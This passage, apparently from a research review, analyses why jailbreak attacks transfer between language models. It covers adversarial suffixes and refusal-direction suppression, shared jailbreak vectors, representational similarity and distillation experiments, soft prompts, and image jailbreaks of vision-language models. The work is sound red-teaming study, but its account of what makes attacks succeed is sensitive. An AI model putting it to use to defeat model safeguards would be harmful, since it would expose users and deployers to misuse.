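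For the within-model analysis, each model supplied 990,000 pairs of a prompt and a suffix. Ball and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several measured quantities at once. It has the form

log-odds of success = constant + b₁ × connectivity + b₂ × push + b₃ × shift + (terms for combinations of these) + adjustments.

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the suffix works on the prompt. Each quantity is in units of its own standard deviation, which makes the coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ comparable.

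This is a mixed-effects regression, which gives each prompt and each suffix its own upward or downward adjustment. The 990,000 pairs are far from independent, because some prompts are easy to jailbreak with almost any suffix and some suffixes work on many prompts. Without the adjustments, a few unusually easy prompts could be mistaken for a general effect of push.

The table shows the main coefficients for suffixes tried on the model they were fitted to.

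| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Marginal R² | 0.688 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.194 |
| Conditional R² | 0.837 | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.661 |

Push has a large positive coefficient in every model and is the strongest predictor in three of the four. On Qwen, the constant is −3.51, so a typical suffix has about a 3% chance of working on a typical prompt. If its push is one standard deviation above average, the chance rises to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase in push raises the chance only from 0.14% to 0.41%, so even a suffix with a strong push nearly always fails.

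On Vicuna, refusal connectivity matters more than push. Vicuna refuses weakly, so some prompts may start so low along the refusal direction that they need hardly any push. The result may also partly reflect which prompts the regressions include. Since 990,000 is exactly 10,000 × 99, the regressions seem to exclude only the prompt each suffix was fitted to and keep prompts that the model answers without a suffix. On a model with high baseline compliance, those prompts would count as successes for every suffix and make connectivity look more important than it is.

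The sign of the orthogonal shift's coefficient varies from model to model, and for Vicuna and Llama 2 it also changed between versions of the paper. The first version used a simpler regression and only one suffix per prompt for those two models, and their coefficients were 0.27 and 1.20. The revised coefficients are −0.78 and −0.28. On its own, a larger shift is associated with more success in all four models. But suffixes with a large shift tend to have a large push as well, and once the regression accounts for push, the shift has no consistent effect.

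Ball and colleagues also found that, in three of the models, a suffix works slightly better on prompts that resemble the one it was fitted to. The coefficient for prompt similarity, measured from the model's own activations, was 0.25 for Qwen, 0.62 for Llama 2, 0.25 for Llama 3.2 and −0.05 for Vicuna. Including similarity hardly changed how much the regression could explain, so how well a suffix works depends little on the subject of the request.

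### What the two R-squared figures mean

An R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression accounts for. A mixed-effects regression has two, which *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* defines in terms of three sources of variation. Let F be the variation that comes from the measured quantities, G the variation tied to particular prompts and suffixes, and E the rest. Then

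marginal R² = F / (F + G + E)

conditional R² = (F + G) / (F + G + E).

For Qwen, the three measurements (push, connectivity and shift) account for 69% of the variation, the particular prompt and suffix account for another 15%, and 16% is unexplained. For Llama 3.2, the figures are 47%, 19% and 34%. Some prompts and suffixes on Llama 3.2 evidently do much better than others for reasons the three measurements don't capture.

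These percentages describe variation in the estimated log-odds, not in the successes and failures themselves. Researchers also have not agreed how to compute R² for such regressions, and *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* calls the matter particularly contentious. The figures are more useful for comparing the models with one another than for measuring how much of jailbreaking anyone has explained.

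A regression also can't show by itself that push causes success, so Ball and colleagues ran interventions. They reworded prompts to lie nearer to the refusal direction or further from it, and they altered the search to favour push or orthogonal shift. Both interventions affected success as expected, but only slightly, and favouring either quantity too heavily made the suffixes worse. This supports a modest causal role for push. It may also mean that push is hard to increase without weakening whatever else makes a suffix work.

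### When the suffix comes from another model

The results so far come from testing each suffix on the model it was fitted to. Ball and colleagues studied transfer between one pair of models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, in both directions. They used 9,900 prompt-suffix pairs each way, a hundredth of the number in the within-model regressions.

Suffixes fitted to Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen repeated the within-model pattern. The coefficients were 1.34 for push, −1.26 for refusal connectivity and 0.53 for orthogonal shift, all statistically significant, with a marginal R² of 0.354 and a conditional R² of 0.666. The suffixes that succeeded tended to be those that moved Qwen's activations away from its own refusal direction. This supports the refusal-direction view, because the pattern might not have appeared if the suffixes had worked by confusing Qwen or by some other route unrelated to refusal.

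The relation is weaker than it was for Qwen's own suffixes. Qwen is the target in both cases, so the difference can't come from how easy the target is to jailbreak. It could come partly from measuring push in standard deviations. If suffixes from Llama 3.2 vary less in how far they push Qwen, then one standard deviation is a smaller change in push and has a smaller effect.

In the other direction, from Qwen to Llama 3.2, no effect was significant. The push coefficient was negative, at −0.99, and the marginal R² was 0.040, probably because so few of these suffixes worked. The regression also seems unreliable. Its constant of −23.25 would give a typical pair less than one chance in ten billion of success, and its conditional R² of 0.983 means that it attributed almost all the variation to particular prompts and suffixes. With so few successes, a regression could miss a strong effect of push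 as easily as a weak one.

The evidence that push matters for transfer therefore comes from a single pair of small models, in one direction only. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked on Qwen much more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Push describes which suffixes succeeded on Qwen, but it doesn't explain this difference. An obvious explanation, under the weak-targets view, is that Qwen is easier to break.

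### Other jailbreaks share part of the mechanism

If refusal depends on a direction that many different texts can suppress, a suffix from another model doesn't need to closely resemble the target's own suffixes. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) offer evidence for this view in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They compared suffixes with jailbreaks that people wrote, such as role-play, odd formatting demands and requests for a poem. Their study covered 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful prompts and seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

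For each jailbreak type that worked on a model, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activation from adding that jailbreak to a prompt. On the four models that were easier to jailbreak (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), the average cosine between the vectors of different types ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, which is high for a space with thousands of dimensions. Vectors for two unrelated changes, translation into Italian and a shift towards happiness, were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

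They then tested whether the resemblance has any practical effect by taking jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracting the vector for one type of jailbreak from the model's activations as it replied. On Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen 14B, the vector computed from suffixes stopped all of the 240 to 260 jailbreaks they tried, nearly all of which were of other types. The vectors from other types did almost as well in most cases. A random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% of the jailbreaks working on the four models.

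Most of the jailbreak vectors also pointed away from a harmfulness direction, which Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery computed in much the same way as the refusal direction. When they removed this component from the vectors, the vectors became less effective at stopping jailbreaks. The average share of jailbreaks that still succeeded rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B and from 0% to 58% on Llama 2 13B, but barely changed on MPT 7B. So suppressing harmfulness is a large part of what the jailbreaks have in common on most of these models. But the vectors still resembled one another almost as much without the harmfulness component, so the jailbreaks also share something that nobody has identified.

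The amount of suppression did not predict which types of jailbreak would work best. Asking for a poem was among the types that lowered the harmfulness reading most, yet it succeeded on only 33% of prompts on Vicuna 13B. One role-play prompt lowered the reading much less on Qwen 14B but succeeded on 96% of prompts. Ball and colleagues found that push had a strong effect, but they compared suffixes with other suffixes. Push may therefore predict which suffixes work well without predicting which types of jailbreak do.

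### Push comes from the target

All of these measurements describe the model under attack. When a suffix found on Llama 3.2 is used on Qwen, its push is the movement of Qwen's activation along Qwen's own refusal direction. That movement helps explain how the suffix got past Qwen, but not why a search that used only Llama 3.2 found a suffix with this effect on Qwen.

A suffix that suppresses the refusal direction in the source model may not suppress it in the target. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* found that text which draws a source model's focus away from the harmful words in a request often fails to mislead the target in the same way. In the comments on Ball and Panickssery's post *Jailbreak steering generalization* (2024), a reader pointed out that suffixes had worked only about 3% of the time on Vicuna 13B. Panickssery replied that they had borrowed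 existing suffixes without refitting them to the model and the prompt, "relying too much on the 'transferable' claim". In the later paper, suffixes fitted to each prompt and model succeeded on 86% of prompts. Because refitting changed both the model and the prompt used in the search, the gap isn't a clean measure of transfer between models. Still, a model can resist borrowed suffixes even when suffixes fitted to it and the prompt usually work.

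The evidence still lacks a comparison between the source and target models. One could measure how strongly each of a large set of suffixes suppresses the refusal direction in both models, using the same prompts, and test how well suppression in the source predicts suppression in the target. If it predicts poorly, then suffixes transfer for some reason other than how strongly they suppress the source's refusal direction. If it predicts well, then suppression carries over, and the two models must have something in common that makes them respond alike to the same meaningless text.

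## The view that similar representations carry the attack across

Two models might respond alike to the same meaningless suffix because they represent text in similar ways and so have the same weaknesses. Testing this requires comparing the models' representations across many inputs, without assuming that their coordinates match.

### Comparing models without matching their axes

Researchers mostly use two measures of representational similarity. The first, mutual nearest neighbours, starts by running the same prompts through both models and recording one activation per prompt. For each prompt, it finds the k other prompts whose activations lie closest and draws an arrow to each of them. Similarity is then the overlap between the two models' sets of arrows:

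similarity = arrows found in both models / arrows found in either model.

The table applies this to five harmless prompts, with two-number activations and k = 1.

| Prompt | Position in model A | Nearest in A | Position in model B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake recipe | (0, 0) | Bread recipe | (0, 0) | Bread recipe |
| Bread recipe | (1, 0) | Pancake recipe | (0, 2) | Poem about bread |
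| Poem about bread | (4, 0) | Poem about rain | (0, 3) | Bread recipe |
| Poem about rain | (4, 2) | Poem about snow | (5, 0) | Poem about snow |
| Poem about snow | (5, 2) | Poem about rain | (5, 1) | Poem about rain |

In model A the poem about bread is near the other poems, and in model B it is near the bread recipe. Three arrows appear in both models: pancake recipe to bread recipe, rain to snow, and snow to rain. Each model has five arrows, so there are 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 distinct arrows, and the similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43.

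The second measure, centered kernel alignment, uses every pair of prompts, not only the closest ones. It first shifts each model's activations so that their average is zero. Then, for every pair of prompts, it multiplies the two activations coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. With five prompts, this gives each model a five-by-five grid of numbers. A number is positive if the two prompts are on the same side of the average and negative if they are on opposite sides. The score is the cosine between the two models' grids, each treated as a list of 25 numbers.

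For the five prompts, the centered kernel alignment score is 0.64. Both models put the recipes far from the poems about rain and snow, and centered kernel alignment gives a lot of weight to such large distances, which the nearest-neighbour measure ignores. A score of 1 means that the grids are identical except for scale, but Li, Vu and colleagues point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) that nobody has established what lower score counts as strong alignment.

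Rotating a model's axes changes neither measure. A quarter turn moves model A's poem about snow from (5, 2) to (−2, 5), but the distances between prompts and the entries in the grid all stay the same. Because each measure starts by comparing prompts within one model, the two models can also have different numbers of coordinates and different tokenizers.

### Twenty models and ten thousand jailbreak prompts

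The main evidence for this view comes from *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The earlier 2025 version describes the experiments in detail.

Angell and colleagues used 20 open chat models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters: seven Llama 3 models (versions 3 to 3.3), seven Gemma models and six Qwen 2.5 models. To measure similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, through each model. They recorded the activation at the last token before the reply, at a layer 80% of the way through the network, and used each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours.

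With these settings, two models with unrelated arrangements would share about one neighbour in a hundred, for a score of about 0.005. A score of 0.5, which few pairs exceeded, means two models share about 67 neighbours in a hundred.

The study used harmless prompts so that the score would not depend on refusal. In a talk on the study, Angell (2026) argued that this makes the test harder, since a link with jailbreaks is more surprising if the prompts have nothing to do with harm. An audience member objected that the same model before and after refusal training would look nearly identical on such prompts, yet refuse very different things. Angell accepted that such counterexamples could exist and said this was why the study used so much data. More data makes the average relation more certain, but a pair of models like this would still be an exception to it.

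The choice of layer may also make the result look stronger than it is. Angell and colleagues picked the layer at 80% depth because similarity there predicted transfer best, and a measure chosen because it fits one set of results will usually fit a new set less well.

The jailbreaks came from an existing benchmark that applies 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a language-model judge scored every answer from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A prompt's strength on a model is its average score, and the prompt succeeds if any answer scores at least 0.5.

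Collecting ten answers per prompt makes a difference, because the same model's scores ranged from 0 to 1 on nearly one prompt in five. But counting the best of ten also makes an attack more likely to count as a success, as explained earlier for repeated tries.

### What the AUROC measures

Angell and colleagues then asked how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). They measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

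Suppose two prompts succeed on the target, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 on the source, and three fail, with strengths of 0.6, 0.1 and 0. That gives six pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher strength in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target, which is different from the transfer rate. If 2,000 of the benchmark's prompts are strong on the source and only the ten strongest succeed on the target, the AUROC is 1, although only 0.5% of the strong prompts transferred. If the target instead complies with 90% of the prompts regardless of their strength on the source, the transfer rate is about 90%, but the AUROC is 0.5.

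The AUROC therefore has an advantage in testing this view, because a target that complies with nearly everything doesn't get a high score just for being weak. But the AUROC is also high whenever the two models share a ranking of attacks, whatever the reason. If role-play works on almost every model and coded text on almost none, an attack's strength on one model will predict its success on another fairly well. A high AUROC between two models then partly reflects which strategies were tested.

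Nobody searched for these prompts on the source model, either. The source is the model whose scores Angell and colleagues used to predict the other model's scores. The benchmark result therefore shows that similar models tend to have the same weaknesses. Shared weaknesses are a condition for transfer, but finding them is not quite the same as showing that a search on one model produces an attack on another.

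### Similar pairs and dissimilar pairs

Among the 380 ordered pairs of the twenty models, no pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some pairs with low similarity had a high one. High similarity therefore seems to be enough for two models to share weaknesses, at least in this sample, but it isn't necessary. Angell called the relation a loose correlation in the talk.

Counting every pair makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, and Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both, so there are only 190 distinct data points. These are not independent, because each model appears in 19 of them. Averaging also hides any difference between the directions, such as the one Ball and colleagues found between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

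The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell links this to the idea that representations converge as models grow. But only six of the 20 models are that large: three Llamas, two Qwens and one Gemma. They form 15 distinct pairs, four of them within a family, so a few unusual pairs could change the result.

Model family is a more serious problem. Pairs within a family had more similar representations than pairs across families. Angell thinks this is to be expected because models in a family are often trained on the same data or on one another's answers. But they probably also have similar safety training, which could lead them to refuse the same things. If so, the similarity of their representations on harmless prompts would reflect their common family, not cause their shared weakness. A later section examines whether similarity still predicts the success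 of suffixes within each family.

Angell and colleagues also report that role-play jailbreaks, which give the model a persona, transfer far more often than ciphers, which encode the request or remove some of its letters. They suggest that attacks in ordinary language exploit what models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. For some ciphers, the explanation may be simpler: a model has to decode the request before it can give a harmful answer, and some models are better at this than others. In an example from the talk, a model given a request without its vowels misread it and explained an ordinary remote-login tool. This misreading explains why the attack failed, regardless of how the model represents harmless prompts.

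### Training a source to resemble its target

A correlation between similarity and shared weaknesses could come from model family, size or capability. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change similarity directly through distillation, training the source model to imitate the target's answers. They then tested whether attacks developed on the source transferred better to the target.

They did this with three pairs, each from two different families:

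| Target (gives the answers) | Source (learns from them) | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 |

(The first row gives the scores before and after, and the other two give the range in which both increases fell.)

The rise in the first pair means the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. Angell and colleagues trained each source on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. They added 5,120 refusals that the source had written before this training, because fine-tuning on harmless answers alone tends to destroy a model's safety training. The data included none of the target's responses to harmful requests.

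Similarity between the source and the target rose sharply at the start of training and then levelled off. Some of the rise may be specific to the 10,000 prompts used to measure it, because they were drawn from the 52,000 instructions used to train the source on the target's answers. Testing on new prompts would show how far the similarity extends.

To measure transfer, Angell and colleagues selected the benchmark prompts that were strong on the source model and averaged their success scores on the target model. This average rose in all three pairs at every strength cut-off they used between 0.5 and 0.9. It rose more for the Gemma and Qwen pair than for the two pairs of smaller models.

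This increase comes from a change in which prompts count as strong on the source. The target and the benchmark prompts stayed the same, so no prompt became better at attacking the target. Suppose four prompts have success scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 on the target. If the first, third and fourth are strong on the source before distillation, their average score on the target is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.33. If only the first and second are strong afterwards, the average rises to 0.85. Distillation made the source a better guide to the target's weaknesses, partly by removing weaknesses that the target never had.

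One role-play jailbreak, for example, had an average strength close to 0.9 on Qwen-2.5 7B but was weak on Llama-3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse requests in that form, and the jailbreak's strength fell sharply. Prompts of this type then dropped out of the selection, which raised the average for those that remained. In the talk, Angell presented the case as an interesting example, not a general finding.

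### What else distillation changes

The experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because it changes similarity without changing either model's size or pretraining. This weakens the objection that transfer depends only on how closely the models are related. But distillation trains the source to reproduce the target's text, so it changes the source's outputs at least as directly as its representations. The source may pick up the target's usual opening phrases, answer length, formatting and tendency to add warnings, any of which could affect which jailbreaks work on it. The experiment would therefore have had much the same result if transfer depended on shared behaviour, as Gupta and colleagues argue.

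Two findings make it harder to attribute transfer to similarity alone. First, transfer and similarity did not rise in step during training. Angell and colleagues attribute this to measuring similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole network, but it could also mean that something else was driving transfer. Second, distillation between two members of the Llama family hardly changed their similarity. Such a pair would be a useful control, because if transfer between them rose anyway, the change in output behaviour would explain it better than similarity would.

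At Angell's talk, an audience member suggested that the extra training itself might have made the source more robust, regardless of which model supplied the answers. Angell replied that the evidence couldn't distinguish this from the source learning something specific to the target. A different control could test this by training the source on harmless answers from an unrelated third model. If those answers raised transfer just as much, similarity to the target would not be the reason for the increase.

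Angell also compared the result with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. In the best-known example, from *Subliminal Learning*, a model learns to prefer owls from number sequences written by a model that prefers owls. But that effect occurs only when the two models share a base model, and each of Angell's three pairs combines models from different families. Angell's result seems more likely to come from the visible content of the 52,000 answers, which contain a lot of information about how a model treats its users. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, note that the evidence for unwanted traits passing through harmless data had been mostly qualitative, and that nobody had systematically measured how much gets through.

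### From human-written jailbreaks to suffixes

Only two of the benchmark's 33 strategies use optimised suffixes, and both suffixes were taken from earlier work. These two strategies account for 626 of the 10,329 prompts, or about 6%, so the overall correlation could be strong even if similarity were unrelated to how well suffixes transfer. Angell said in the talk that suffixes were among the less successful attacks in the study and transferred less than the original work on them had suggested.

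The most relevant evidence comes from a smaller experiment. Angell and colleagues fitted new suffixes to each source model before and after its distillation, then tried them on the target. Suffixes fitted to the distilled source transferred better at every strength cut-off and in all three pairs. Angell described the gain as marginal for the smallest models and as a relative increase of almost 50% or more for larger ones. A 50% relative increase could be from 2% to 3% or from 20% to 30%, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the resulting suffixes are.

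This experiment addresses the earlier worry about selection better than the benchmark does, because the suffixes are new and their success on the target can really improve. It also tests transfer in the strict sense, since the search used only the source. But it doesn't separate the effect of similar representations from the effect of similar behaviour. The search optimised suffixes to produce a harmful answer in the source's own wording, which was closer to the target's after distillation. A suffix might have transferred better only because it was fitted to an answer that the target was likely to write.

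The experiment also covers only three pairs, with one training run each and one kind of suffix search. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that suffixes found this way may transfer more easily than other attacks. Within these limits, the experiment is direct evidence that making a source model more like its target makes the source's suffixes more effective against the target, although it is uncertain which kind of similarity matters.

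Some evidence also comes from models that share a base. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that a base model's activations predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would transfer to a model fine-tuned from it. This fits the idea that fine-tuned models inherit some weaknesses from their base model, but it doesn't explain transfer between unrelated families.

### How similar arrangements could let gibberish through

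Similar representations of ordinary text, such as recipes and poems, don't by themselves explain why two models react alike to a meaningless string. Angell suggested superposition as a possible link, the idea that a model represents more features of its input than it has dimensions. The directions for those features then can't all be at right angles, so strengthening one feature also changes the measured strength of others.

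Suppose a two-dimensional model has three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. One direction represents refusal, and a harmful request produces a reading of 1 along it. If added text activates the second feature at strength 1, the refusal reading falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the text also activates the third feature at the same strength, the reading falls to 0. Neither of these two features has anything to do with refusal, and a person reading the text would see no reason for the change.

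A second model with the same three features at the same angles would lose its refusal reading in the same way, even if its axes were rotated. In a real model the overlaps would be smaller and far more numerous, and a search could find text that combines many of them. On this account, which connects the refusal-direction and similar-representations views, the suffix suppresses refusal in both models because their features overlap in similar ways.

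Angell presented this idea as consistent with the findings of Arditi and colleagues, not as something the experiments had tested. He thought it fitted suffixes better than role-play, which seems to work by setting a model's helpfulness against its caution. The nearest-neighbour score tests the idea only indirectly, because two models could group harmless prompts similarly and still differ in the small angles between features that a suffix exploits.

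### Where the similarity comes from

If attacks transfer because models have similar representations, we still need to explain why separately trained models would have them. The best-known explanation is the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024. Angell and colleagues summarise it as the claim that models trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One argument for it is that larger models have to perform more tasks, and fewer representations of the world work well for all of those tasks.

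Li and colleagues note that nobody had tested this argument about tasks experimentally. They also suspected a simpler cause, that models learn from the same data. Large models such as GPT, Llama and PaLM all trained partly on Wikipedia, books and Common Crawl, a vast copy of the web. To separate the two causes, they trained pairs of small networks and controlled how much the networks in each pair had in common. For their main results, they measured similarity with centered kernel alignment.

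In the data experiments, both networks in a pair were trained on the same task, with anywhere from none to all of their training examples in common. The networks included image classifiers, image generators and small language models trained on either Shakespeare or simple stories. Pairs that shared more data had more similar representations, with few exceptions, mostly among the image generators.

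Varying the task was harder, because two networks that learn different categories usually see different examples as well. Li and colleagues solved this by using images that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour. They showed both networks the same images and varied how much the labels overlapped. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, the labels had one attribute in common, so one network might learn shape and digit, for example, and the other shape and colour. At the highest level, both learned all three attributes. Similarity rose with the overlap in labels.

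A third set of experiments increased both kinds of overlap together. In a clear exception, classifiers with less overlap looked more similar for two of the image collections when tested on the kind of images they had learned from. Li and colleagues think training on a wider range of categories caused this by spreading out the activations and increasing the differences between networks.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the similarity score. It was 0.360 for overlap in data, 0.566 for overlap in tasks and 0.747 for both together. These figures describe how closely similarity follows overlap, not how similar the networks become. Comparing data and tasks as causes is also imprecise, because the task figure comes from one type of classifier and one artificial image set.

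The study also found that representations were generally less similar on test data unlike the training data than on test data that resembled it. Nearly all jailbreak suffixes are unlike anything in a model's training text, so two models with very similar representations of Alpaca prompts may have much less similar representations of a request with a suffix attached. Measuring similarity on such requests would better test whether similarity helps suffixes transfer.

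Li and colleagues compared only networks of the same design, none close to the size of a commercial chat model. If their results hold at larger scales, the overlap in chat models' training text and tasks would be enough to explain why their representations are similar. That overlap would probably also make the models' answers more alike. Models with similar representations would then tend to behave similarly, so the correlation that Angell and colleagues found could appear even if the attacks transferred because of shared behaviour.

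## The view that models share behaviour, not internal geometry

Similar behaviour may be enough for a suffix to transfer between two models, even if they represent text in unrelated ways. Gupta and colleagues made this argument in a 2025 preprint and in a revised version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, which they presented at ICLR in 2026. Their argument distinguishes attacks by where they enter a model.

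An input-space attack changes something that every model accepts in the same form, such as text or pixels. A representation-space attack changes the numbers inside one model. An example is a soft prompt, a list of vectors that an attacker with access to the weights supplies in place of token embeddings. No text corresponds to a soft prompt, so nobody could type one into a chat window. Gupta and colleagues argue that input-space attacks can transfer whenever two models compute similar functions, but that representation-space attacks transfer only if the models' coordinates also line up.

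### Two networks with the same function

The argument starts from a proof about a very simple network. The network turns an input x into a list of H activations, φ(x), and then multiplies these by a list of weights w to get a single output, w · φ(x). To build a second network, take any invertible matrix Q, multiply the activations by its inverse, and multiply the weights by its transpose (Q with rows and columns swapped). The two changes cancel:

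(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input changes both outputs by the same amount, and input-space attacks transfer perfectly between them.

Now suppose an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the activations. The source's output rises by w · δ, and the target's by (Qᵀw) · δ. The best δ of a given length points along w. If Q is a rotation, the share of the effect that remains on the target is

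R = cos(θ),

where θ is the angle between the two networks' weight vectors. This is the same result that Demontis and colleagues derived for image classifiers, with activations in place of pixels.

For example, suppose the target is the source network with its weights and activations rotated by a quarter turn. If the source's weights w are (3, 4) and an input produces the activation (1, 2), the output is 3 + 8 = 11. The target's weights are then (−4, 3) and its activation is (−2, 1), so its output is also 8 + 3 = 11. Adding (0.6, 0.8) directly to the activations raises the source's output by 5 but leaves the target's unchanged, because −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. If an edit to the input moves the source's activation by (0.6, 0.8), it moves the target's by (−0.8, 0.6), and both outputs rise by 5.

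For a random rotation, R averages zero and has a variance of 1/H. Many language models of about 7 billion parameters have H = 4,096. R then has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, and an average magnitude of √(2/(πH)), or about 0.012. A representation-space attack would keep about 1.2% of its effect on average, and half the time it would push the target the wrong way. The chance of keeping even 10%, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

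The proof shows that an input-space attack can transfer between models whose axes don't match. It can't show that real models are similar enough for attacks to transfer, because it assumes the two functions are identical. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

### Image classifiers and soft prompts

Gupta and colleagues tested the nearest real case to the proof, a set of networks with the same design and task. They used ten ResNet18 classifiers, a standard small image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They searched for a single change that would fool one classifier, the source, on many pictures. A change to the pixels fooled the other classifiers about as often as the source, or slightly less. A change to the activations at an inner layer fooled only the source, whichever layer they chose.

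For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts of 80 vectors. A vector from one model fits into another only if both have the same width, so they sorted eight models (from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters) into groups with widths of 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120. Soft prompts that jailbroke their source model almost never worked on the other models in its group. However, the search for soft prompts was unstable and often failed on the source model too, which Gupta and colleagues say limits their conclusions about language models.

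They also tried a case in which the axes should match. They fine-tuned one 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these, and many worked as well on the target as on the source. The cosine between two models' activations for the same text compares coordinates directly, so it measures whether the axes match. It averaged above 0.9 in this group and below 0.05 for models from different companies.

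An older experiment makes a cleaner comparison, because it moves the same prompt between models in both forms. Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, fitted five-vector soft prompts to BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, to make them complete facts such as a person's place of birth. A soft prompt fitted to the base version of BERT gave 51% accuracy on BERT and 0.1% on RoBERTa. Wu and colleagues then replaced each vector with the nearest real token and passed the result on as tokens. Accuracy on BERT fell to 12.9%, but on RoBERTa it rose to 10.9%. Rounding to real tokens destroyed most of the prompt's power, and nearly all of what was left carried over. (Some of that remainder may come from the name of the person in the question, which is there whatever the prompt.)

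Wu and colleagues also transferred the vectors themselves between models. They described each vector by its cosine similarities to the embeddings of 8,192 tokens that both models use, then searched the target model's embedding space for a vector with the same similarities. These translated prompts worked far better than direct copies. The target model could evidently use the prompt's content once it was expressed relative to shared tokens, so the main obstacle was a mismatch of coordinates.

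These results support the claim that representation-space attacks need matching axes to transfer. They are weaker evidence about why suffixes transfer, because soft prompts differ from suffixes in other ways. A soft prompt of 80 vectors of width 4,096 contains 327,680 numbers that the search can adjust smoothly, whereas a typical suffix has about 20 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A soft prompt can also lie far from the embedding of any real token, where training has done little to shape the model's responses. For these reasons, a soft prompt could overfit to its source model even if the axes matched.

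### Images that jailbreak only one model

A vision-language model takes pictures as well as text. Usually, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small projector network converts these into vectors that a language model can process, and the language model generates the answer. One might expect a picture that jailbreaks one vision-language model to jailbreak others, since adversarial pictures transfer between classifiers and jailbreak suffixes transfer between language models.

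Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on more than 40 open models, built on language models such as Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. They could always find an image that jailbroke the model it was fitted to, but the image had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Fitting one image to eight models at once took about as many steps as fitting it to one, and the image still failed on every model outside the eight.

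An image fitted to a single model transferred only to near-copies of that model, and only partially. In one test, four models started from identical weights and were trained on overlapping data. An image fitted to one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source model. In another, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted an image to a model after one pass through its training data and tried it on the same model after three passes. It scored about 40%, against 30% without an attack. Giving the projector a separate training stage at the start prevented transfer altogether. An image fitted to eight near-copies of a target transferred almost completely, except when the target's projector had that separate stage.

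The distinction between input and representation does not easily explain these failures, because all of these models take pixels as input. The proof implies that an image jailbreak should transfer between any two vision-language models that compute similar functions. The models must therefore respond differently to these images, although they presumably describe ordinary photographs in much the same way.

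Gupta and colleagues argue that an adversarial image in effect attacks a model's representation space. Text reaches a language model as tokens, but an image passes through a projector that each vision-language model learned separately. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, their preprint, describes the resulting vectors as geometrically orthogonal from one model to the next. In its measurements, activations just after the projector were dissimilar for every pair of models, but final-layer activations were highly similar for pairs with the same language model.

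They tested this by optimising the vectors that the projector would have produced, rather than the pixels, and inserting those vectors into other models. The attack then transferred. This was probably because the language models behind the projectors were related, since soft prompts enter at the same point and failed to transfer between unrelated models. If so, two projectors can produce very different vectors for the same picture while the language models behind them respond similarly to any given vector.

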